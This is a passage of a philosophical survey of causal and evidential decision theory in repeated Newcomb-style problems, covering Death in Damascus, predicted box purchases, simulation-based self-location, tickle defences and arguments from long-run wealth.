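Lu sets out Ahmed's calculation in *On Dicing with Death*. Let y be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, and let e be the fee.

- Staying in Damascus is worth 10y
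- Going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − y)
- Tossing the coin is worth 5 − e

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the toss, however small the fee. Ahmed takes this as a counterexample to CDT, since Death nearly always finds people who choose a city themselves but finds only half of those who toss. Suppose Death foresees every unaided choice and the fee is 0.10. Over 100 rounds, someone who always buys the toss can expect 490, while someone who never does gets nothing.

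Lu replies that the story needs to explain how Death can foresee so much about the man and nothing about the coin. He argues that the case for tossing looks weaker once it does. But a plausible explanation exists for at least one kind of agent, a computer program. Anyone who has the program's code and the seed of its random-number generator can predict whatever it does on its own, but not how a physical coin will land.

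The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in a post also titled *Dicing with death*. He objects that Ahmed's calculation holds the man's beliefs fixed while his inclinations change. A causal deliberator cannot settle on either city, so he ends up undecided and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Schwarz quotes Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". The results then depend on which chance events Death can foresee:

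| Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − e |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| only the tie-break | no stable choice | 5 − e |
| both | 0, with no stable choice | 0 |

In the first two rows, CDT does better because its follower ends up choosing at random without having to select that as an option. This comparison is a little unfair to evidential decision theory (EDT), because if agents could choose to stay undecided, EDT would recommend it too and its follower would also average 5.

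Ahmed has the third row in mind, where an undecided man is sure to meet Death, so every definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. But if he is certain that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo gives him the same chance of survival and saves the fee. No state of mind is an equilibrium. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but finds it less absurd when the penalty for tossing is severe. If the man would lose both arms by tossing, and was sure he would toss, he would have good reason to go straight to Aleppo instead. Schwarz suggests that CDT might give no recommendation in such cases, or that a rule might be added for ranking states that are not equilibria. The natural ranking, by expected payoff, puts tossing first.

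If CDT gives no recommendation, an agent facing this problem every day has no guidance. The additional rule gives the agent the right habit, but only by judging the decision to toss together with the accompanying prediction. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) go further. They think Ahmed's case shows that CDT's list of dependency hypotheses is too short, and they propose functional decision theory instead.

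### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which CDT recommends giving money away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. She predicts correctly with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. The first box contains money if she predicted anything except its purchase, so the probabilities are

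- first box full: p₀ + p₂
- second box full: p₀ + p₁

The buyer's probabilities that each box is full add up to 1 + p₀, where p₀ is the probability that the seller predicted no purchase, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. But the box the buyer chooses is full only a quarter of the time, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Over 1,000 rounds, the buyer expects to gain at least $500 but loses $250 on average.

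The seller needs little skill at prediction. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses slightly more than a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are predictable enough for this. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts its opponents' moves from past play. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

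The buyer can turn the loss into a profit by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller cannot predict. If the seller fills one of the two boxes, the buyer finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 a round on average. Choosing each box with probability 1/2 is then the only ratifiable policy. But ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the toss, and a buyer that breaks ties alphabetically keeps losing money. If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss, no policy is ratifiable. If she can see the buyer toss a coin and then empties the boxes, CDT rejects the toss because it causes a loss, and the buyer goes back to choosing a box without the coin and losing money.

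Noticing its losses does not necessarily help the buyer. However many empty boxes it has found, it still knows that at least one of today's boxes is full, so the causal calculation still favours buying. But the buyer may learn from past rounds how the seller makes her predictions. If she only expects it to repeat its last purchase, it can switch boxes every time and gain $2 a round. If she also foresees the switching and is still right three times in four, the buyer keeps losing.

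A learner that tracks the average payoff of each act would do better. It would record −$0.25 for each box and $0 for buying nothing, so it would stop buying. Its averages estimate the payoff given each act, which is the quantity EDT uses. A strict causal theorist would say they do not measure the effect of buying a particular box today.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer cannot commit to refusing on Tuesday and knows it will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday, it treats that purchase like any other uncertain event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. If this happens every week, the buyer loses $10.40 a year, although it could have refused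 both offers at no cost.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this reversal worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, where the two verdicts differ because the predictor's scan takes place between them. In this case, the seller makes her prediction before both decisions, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

One repair is for the agent to follow, on Tuesday, the policy it would have chosen on Monday. It then avoids the certain loss by declining to pay the $0.20, because a policy of buying nothing is better than a policy of paying. But the seller had already made her prediction by Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes still looks best, and the agent still loses $0.25 on average. The repair also doesn't help with a single offer that has no earlier decision. In a long series, it would stop the losses from every prediction made after the agent chose its policy. Oesterheld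 and Conitzer worry that the repair makes the theory's advice depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The repaired theory recommends taking one box, but it would recommend taking both if there were no peppermint decision, because the agent would then have no decision before the scan from which to choose a policy. In repeated Newcomb with a new scan each round, this problem affects only the first round, since every later scan has a decision before it.

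Another repair lets the buyer hold several probability distributions and judge each act by its lowest expected value across them. Under one distribution, the first box is probably empty, and under another, the second is, so the buyer refuses both. This version of CDT still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, instead appeals to risk aversion to defend CDT in related cases, but regards the right causal response to pure instability as an open problem. Risk aversion seems a weak defence against a long series of small offers, because a buyer who thinks each purchase is worth at least $0.50 on average should see little risk in making 1,000 of them.

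Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That description is fair if the seller can predict the agent even when it tries to be unpredictable. But she loses money against an agent with a private coin and a sensible rule for ties, unless she can also detect the randomising.

### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal keeps CDT's rule but changes what the agent believes about its own situation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts so closely that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation. Neither act then dominates the other. If the agent is real, taking both boxes is better by K, whatever the simulation did. If it is the simulation, taking one box puts M in the real participant's opaque box, whatever the real participant then does.

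Let w be the agent's probability of being the simulation. CDT recommends one box when wM is greater than (1 − w)K, which means

w > K/(M + K)

The threshold for w is about 0.001 with the standard prizes and 1/3 with the small stakes. Neal sets w at 1/2, which exceeds both. If the predictor runs a fresh simulation every round, this reason for one-boxing applies even in a known last round, when a good record no longer has value.

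The argument assumes that the simulation is conscious in the same way as the participant and that it cares what the real participant receives. Neal derives the first assumption from functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either act, so the agent should decide as if it were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in an agent that can never rule out being the real participant.

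He also applies the argument to a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Seen from outside, the best policy with the standard prizes is to one-box with probability 0.99983. Neal shows that an agent in the middle of the problem can reach the same policy. It has one chance in four of being real and three in four of being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

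−K/4 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M

This is zero at p = 0.99983. If p rises, the expression becomes negative and the agent has a reason to lower p. If p falls slightly, the agent has a reason to raise p. The mixture is therefore stable. Without the uncertainty about who it is, the agent would always see an advantage of K in taking both boxes.

The same expression also permits a much worse policy. At p = 0, it equals −K/4, because two simulations that are certain to take both boxes outvote a third. An agent that always takes both boxes therefore has no causal reason to change. With the small stakes, an agent whose inclination to one-box starts above 0.092 moves towards the optimal mixture and averages 10.22 a round, while one that starts below 0.092 moves towards two-boxing and averages 5.

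Neal also discusses Newcomb insurance, a variant from Ahmed's work that involves a sequence of decisions. He argues that this scenario could arise only with a predictor that simulates thoughts. CDT may then be unstable, and he thinks an agent using CDT can sometimes end up making a random choice in its own mind. He holds that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

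A simplified case, with numbers that are not Neal's, shows how insurance can produce an equilibrium of this kind. Let the stakes be 10 and 5, let the predictor run one accurate simulation, and let an insurer charge no premium and pay the participant 5 whenever the prediction is wrong. If the participant and the simulation each one-box with probability p, the causal advantage of one-boxing is 7.5 − 10p. An agent certain of either choice would therefore prefer the other. The only equilibrium is p = 0.75, which is stable and is also the optimal policy, with an average payoff of 10.625.

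### Can beliefs recover the optimal policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. They start with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. One can model it as tossing a coin, then simulating the agent on heads and filling the opaque box at random on tails. The agent then faces the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how to assign probabilities when one possible world contains more copies of you than another. "Halfers" keep the coin's probabilities at 1/2 each, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give more weight to the world with more copies, which raises that chance to 1/3.

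Whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder can change its income. Suppose the accuracy is 0.8 and the stakes are small, so that one-boxing averages 8 and two-boxing 7. An accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a simulation in 60 per cent of rounds. A halfer assigns probability 0.3 to being the simulation, which is below the threshold of 1/3 for one-boxing, so it takes both boxes. A thirder assigns 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so it takes one. In general, a thirder one-boxes exactly when (2R − 1)M exceeds K, which is also when one-boxing has the higher average payoff.

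Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown that thirding, suitably generalised, makes CDT compatible with the optimal policy when all the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this to other response functions in several ways:

- If the response function is a polynomial of a suitable kind, a fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. The majority-of-three rule is an example.
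- If it is continuous, a sequence of simulation models can approximate it, and some policies that CDT permits in those models approach the optimal ones.
- If it is differentiable, the agent can adopt self-locating beliefs that match how the prediction responds to small changes in its policy. This gives the earlier result that CDT permits every optimal policy.

The theorems have limits in repeated play. They show that CDT permits the optimal policy, but it can also permit worse ones, as it does under the majority rule. They also require the choices to be independent given the policies, which fails if an act-reading predictor foresees how the agent's coin will land. Finally, the agent must use the same probabilities wherever it finds itself, so the theorems do not cover strategies that depend on a record, such as keeping a narrow majority of one-box choices. CDT can still recommend those strategies,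 because each choice affects later boxes.

None of these methods applies to response functions that jump, such as one with a threshold at 1/2. In some problems with such functions, no reasonable self-locating beliefs are enough.

A causal theorist may also ask why the agent should hold such beliefs when nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in somebody else's mind. Neal would not extend identification to such cases. When the predictor relies on statistics about groups of people, the participant knows that it is a real participant. On his view, an agent that meets such a predictor every day has a causal reason to one-box only if its choices affect later predictions.

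## Evidential decision theory over many rounds

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges a choice by what it indicates about the boxes. With many rounds instead of one, the agent can judge either its choice in the current round or its overall strategy this way. EDT can recommend taking both boxes in the first case and only one in the second.

### The next act or the whole policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend EDT in two ways to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result. A hidden state, such as a disposition the predictor has detected, influences both the agent's acts and its observations. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and the act it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also treats its plans for all later rounds as evidence. CDT has only one extension,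 because under CDT a planned act is not evidence about anything that happens before it.

In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but infected people do it more often. The agent may meet a kitten later, and before that it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent changes its belief about the parasite only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent uses more evidence but makes the odder choice, because it skips a medical test based on a plan it may never carry out.

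Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. Their agents make a new decision at every step, so the two versions of EDT agree in the last round. A simpler rule for an agent that randomises is to fix one probability p of taking one box for all rounds, choosing the p that gives the highest expected payoff conditional on p. Below, policy-level EDT means this rule, and act-level EDT means conditioning on the act in the current round.

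### How much an act reveals about the box

Let g be the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. In a single round, act-level EDT recommends one box when

g > K/M

The right-hand side is 0.001 with the standard prizes and 0.5 with the small stakes of 10 and 5.

Against an act-reading predictor, g is 2R − 1 in every round, because the agent's act is evidence about the box's contents even if the agent knows its own habits perfectly. An agent following act-level EDT therefore takes one box in every round when R exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5005. Policy-level EDT gives the same result, because V(p) rises with p above that threshold.

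Now suppose the predictor reads the policy and the agent knows its own p. Then

P(full | one box, p) = P(full | both boxes, p) = f(p)

Once the agent knows p, its act provides no further evidence about the box (in statistical terms, p screens off the act from the box). Hence g is zero, and an act-level EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. A policy-level EDT agent still compares values of V(p) and, with a proportional response, chooses p = 1. The table gives average payoffs at the small stakes for an agent that knows its own policy.

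| Predictor | Act-level EDT | Policy-level EDT | CDT, act by act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-reader, R = 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Policy-reader, f(p) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Policy-reader, f(p) = p | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Policy-reader, majority of three draws | 5 | 10.22 | 5 |

Any given policy earns the same average payoff against either of the first two predictors, yet act-level EDT earns 9 against one and 6 against the other. An EDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes cannot calculate the probability of a full box given one-boxing, because it assigns one-boxing a probability of zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent's model of itself to give every act a positive probability.

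Policy-level EDT recommends the policy that CDT would commit to before the predictor's scan, but unlike CDT, it still recommends that policy after the scan. Even if the predictor read the agent's genes at birth, a policy of one-boxing is still evidence of favourable genes.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a contract that costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Their evidential agents refuse it because they will take one box anyway. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, and with a near-perfect predictor it gets about $700,000 instead of $1,000. Against a policy-reader, an act-level evidential agent that knows its own p needs the contract as much as the causal agent does.

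### An agent that is still learning its habits

Most agents know something about their own habits without knowing p exactly. Suppose an agent treats its choices as independent draws from a fixed but unknown p, and starts by regarding every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The predictor knows p and fills the box with probability f(p) = p. The agent remembers n past choices and one-boxed in k of them.

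By Bayes' rule, its estimate of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Today's choice will be one more draw, so the estimate becomes

- (k + 2)/(n + 3) if it takes one box
- (k + 1)/(n + 3) if it takes both

With a proportional response, these are also the probabilities that today's box is full. They differ by g = 1/(n + 3), however often the agent has one-boxed before. Act-level EDT therefore recommends one box when

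M/(n + 3) > K

With the standard prizes, the agent takes one box when n + 3 is below 1,000, that is, when it has seen fewer than 997 past rounds. In the first round, the chance of a full box is 2/3 given one-boxing and 1/3 given two-boxing. After 997 rounds of one-boxing, the chances are 0.999 and 0.998. The difference is then worth $1,000, so the agent is indifferent, and in later rounds it takes both boxes. With Mackie's prizes, where the opaque box holds $10,000, one-boxing lasts seven rounds. At the small stakes, the agent takes both boxes from the start.

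The figure of 997 depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent does not see what past boxes contained.** If it does, each opened box is a second draw from p. The difference becomes 1/(2n + 3), and one-boxing ends after 499 rounds.
- **It starts with no opinion about p.** If its initial confidence were equivalent to having already seen 1,000 choices, it would take both boxes in the first round.
- **It thinks p never changes.** An agent that trusted only its last 100 choices would never reduce g below 1/103, and would take one box forever.
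- **It counts only today's payoff.** Today's act is also evidence about the boxes in later rounds. In a game of 100,000 rounds without discounting, an agent that added up this evidence would one-box until the last 99 rounds.

The third assumption does not hold for the agent itself, which takes one box 997 times and then takes both boxes in every later round. If the predictor responds to the agent's current policy, the agent finds a million in each of the first 997 rounds and an empty box in every round after that, so its long-run average is K. An agent with a poor memory would do much better, because it would keep learning something about itself from its acts.

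### The tickle defence

Philosophers had considered whether self-knowledge makes EDT take both boxes long before anyone applied the idea to a series. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that it does. Something about the agent must influence both its choice and the prediction, or the predictor could not be so accurate. In a rational agent, Eells said, this common cause can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has whatever information its act would give about the box. Writing T for that knowledge,

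P(full | act, T) = P(full | T)

The tickle defense is named after an imagined tickle in the little finger that occurs only when the box is full. Someone who felt it would learn nothing more about the box from their own choice. Eells thought that knowledge of one's own mind could have the same effect, and called this knowledge a "metatickle". Jeffrey gave a similar argument without the common cause. An agent that has finished deliberating already knows what it prefers, so the act gives it no new information.

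In the repeated problem, knowing p works as a metatickle against a policy-reader, because the agent's choice then gives no further evidence about the prediction. The 997-round agent acquires this knowledge gradually from its record. No such knowledge is enough against an act-reader, because the prediction also matches the part of the choice that the agent leaves to chance. Neal rules out the metatickle defence by stipulating that the accuracy stays at R whatever the participant knows.

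Lewis objected that the defence covers too few agents. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knows itself cannot face a Newcomb problem. But he argued that a decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may be influenced by something other than their beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those are. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies that CDT also makes heavy demands, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that it is fair to compare the best version of each theory.

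### Can deliberation supply the tickle?

Skyrms raised a different difficulty in the 1980s by asking how an agent would get from its first thoughts to the self-knowledge that Eells described. In the evidential version of Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent leans more and more towards the act with the higher evidential value. The correlation between act and box vanishes as the agent becomes certain of either act but remains strong while the agent is undecided.

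Let q be the agent's inclination to take both boxes, and suppose, for example, that g = 3.2q(1 − q). This is 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided and zero when it is certain. At the small stakes, the two acts have equal value when g is 0.5, which happens at q ≈ 0.194 and q ≈ 0.806. Between these points, one-boxing looks better and q falls. Below 0.194, two-boxing looks better and q rises. An agent that starts below 0.806 therefore settles at 0.194, leaning towards one box without becoming certain to take it. Only an agent that starts above 0.806 becomes certain to take both. With the standard prizes, q settles at about 0.0003 instead, so the agent is almost sure to take one box.

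Huttegger thinks Skyrms stops the process too early. At the sticking point, the acts are equally good but still correlated with the box, so the agent has more to learn about itself. Huttegger lets the correlation shrink as a separate process that continues even when the acts are tied. In the example, g then falls below 0.5, two-boxing becomes the better act, and q rises until the agent is certain to take both boxes, even if it leaned towards one-boxing at first.

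This makes EDT agree with CDT, but it lowers the agent's average payoff over many rounds. Suppose the agent's final inclination becomes its actual probability of taking both boxes, and the predictor responds in proportion. At the small stakes, an agent stuck at 0.194 averages 9.03 a round, while one that completes Huttegger's deliberation averages 5.

Huttegger allows that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent chooses than the agent can find out by reflection. He says such an agent does not regard itself as acting with "integrity", because it thinks that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects its choice. With the standard prizes, EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the correlation falls below 0.001, so even a slight suspicion that the predictor has extra information is enough to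 keep the agent one-boxing.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to a version of the Death in Damascus problem in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. If Death predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, an agent following ordinary EDT stays in Damascus, because staying has an expected value of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. A deliberating causal agent remains undecided and is slightly less likely to flee than to stay. The evidential agent in Huttegger's model often reaches a firm decision, but the outcome can depend on exactly how its self-knowledge grows, whereas in Newcomb's problem those details don't affect the final choice.

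### Information that an evidential agent avoids

In another version of the problem, from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes anyway. An evidential agent that expects to one-box refuses to look, because it would take both boxes once it saw the contents, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. With R = 0.9 and the standard prizes, the evidential agent would therefore pay up to $799,000 a round to avoid looking, even though the opaque box is already full or empty.

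Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers this kind of reversal a defect in EDT. In his version, Mary can win $10 from one box and is sure of $1 from the other. She types her choice into a computer and sees what the boxes contain before anybody acts on it. Before she looks, EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2 if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Yet she knows in advance that, whatever she sees, she will wish she had typed "both". Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision merely because she will learn more. CDT meets this requirement in Newcomb's problem because it ranks two-boxing higher both before and after Mary sees the contents.

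An evidential theorist can answer that Mary does better by keeping to her first choice. Over a series of such rounds she averages $9, whereas someone who always types "both" averages $2. The main dispute between the two theories is whether these averages are a reason to one-box.

### The argument from wealth

One-boxers predictably end up richer than two-boxers. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Repetition seems to strengthen it, because over enough rounds luck no longer explains the gap. But the argument supports one-boxing more directly than it supports EDT, because an act-level evidential agent that knows its own p ends up as poor as a causal agent against a policy-reader.

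Causal theorists reply that one-boxers and two-boxers faced different boxes. With R = 0.9, one-boxers average $799,000 more per round. They find the million in 90 per cent of their rounds, compared with 10 per cent for two-boxers, which is worth $800,000 per round, and they give up $1,000 each time. The causal theorist counts only the $1,000 as a result of the choice. Gallow develops this idea in *Riches and Rationality*, in a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, rather than how much it ends up with.

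A closely related reply is that a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that some philosophers cannot consistently use this defence. In a Frankfurt case, a person acts of their own accord, but a hidden device would have made them do the same thing if they had been about to choose otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who accepts the usual claim that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise must give up the defence in Newcomb's problem.

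How well these replies work over many rounds depends on why one agent keeps finding fuller boxes than another. If the predictor reads the agent's policy before each round, a two-boxer finds empty boxes because of its policy, and could get fuller ones in future by changing it. By Gallow's standard of wealth creation, the one-boxing policy would then seem to create the million, though no single act of one-boxing would. If the agent's genes settled every prediction at birth, changing the policy now would not affect the boxes, and the causal reply applies to the whole series.

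### Repeated bets on the Yankees

Arntzenius answers the argument from wealth with a series of bets in which EDT foreseeably loses. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Always betting on the Yankees yields an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per bet, while always betting on the Red Sox yields 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. Without further information, both EDT and CDT choose the Yankees.

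Now a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells Mary, just before she bets, whether she will win or lose her bet. If she is going to win, the Yankees bet pays $1 and the Red Sox bet pays $2. If she is going to lose, the Yankees bet costs $2 and the Red Sox bet costs $1. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox after either announcement, and over 100 bets Mary can expect to lose $70. A causal agent that ignores the announcements and always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $70.

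Ahmed and Price make two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, and it draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation makes sense. In a long series, for example, a causal bettor might know from experience that he always backs the Yankees. If he hears that he will lose, he can infer that the Red Sox will win. Under CDT, he should then bet on the Red Sox, but if he did, he would win, contrary to the announcement. Arntzenius avoids this by assuming that the bettor has no beliefs about which bet he will choose, but that is hard to believe of someone who has placed hundreds of bets.

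Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Separating the bets by announcement shows what is at stake:

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

After either announcement, Red Sox bettors do $1 better, but their overall average is lower because they hear bad news far more often. If Mary should compare herself only with people who have heard the same announcement, EDT gives her the better bet each time.

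Causal theorists will find this defence familiar. Two-boxers also do better than one-boxers among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones, but average less overall because they more often find the box empty. An evidential theorist can reply that the cases differ, because Mary has heard the announcement when she bets, while the player in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the box. Arif Ahmed relies on this difference in a later book, where he says that an outcome is foreseeable in the relevant sense only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence available when choosing. The blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* accepts that EDT does not foreseeably do worse in that sense, but asks why we should judge a decision rule by it. Someone choosing a rule for a season of bets would surely care about the $140 difference.

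Policy-level EDT gives a better answer to that person. If Mary chooses her policy before the first announcement and keeps to it, she backs the Yankees throughout and can expect to win $70, but she must ignore information she has when she bets. Ignoring such information can look strange, as in Arntzenius's second example, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $10 in the first box only for people who will leave the dollar in the second box even when they can see both sums. Act-level EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so their followers find the first box empty and earn $1 a round, while a policy-level evidential agent earns $10. Arntzenius calls people who leave the dollar "insane" and says that their wealth is hardly an argument for their rationality.

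In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) says that for almost any two theories, somebody can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other. He gives a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Average wealth in one problem therefore cannot establish that a theory is right in general. But an agent that knows it will face that problem every day can still use average wealth to choose a policy.

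### Shocks in place of money

In *Newcomb University*, Elga (2019) describes a causal and an evidential theorist who both look irrational when they apply their theories repeatedly. Professor Causey, the causal theorist, works in a building with special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans people nearby and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks the person either way, but slightly harder if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant tune if they do touch it. Touching is better in either case, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while the cats in the building soon learn to leave the outlets alone.

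Professor Evidentia wants her visitors to receive as few shocks as possible. A week before each visit, a device predicts whether she will shock the visitor with a stun gun. If it predicts that she won't, it immediately gives the visitor 20 shocks, and otherwise it gives none. Evidentia fires the gun when the visitor arrives, because a visitor she shocks almost certainly receives only that one shock. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened the week before, she puts her fingers in her ears, because she wouldn't fire if she knew.

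Elga says the two cases have the same structure, so a theory that implies one professor is at fault must also imply that the other is not. He suspects that irrelevant details distort our intuitions about at least one of the cases, and thinks a defender of either theory should explain why the opposing intuition is tempting.

EDT and CDT disagree less over a long series. If Evidentia receives one visitor a week, a policy of firing leads to about 52 shocks a year, compared with about 1,040 for a policy of refraining. For visitors the device has not yet assessed, CDT also recommends committing to fire, just as it recommends that Causey commit to leaving the outlets alone before the next outlet scans him. The two theories still disagree about the visitor already in the room.
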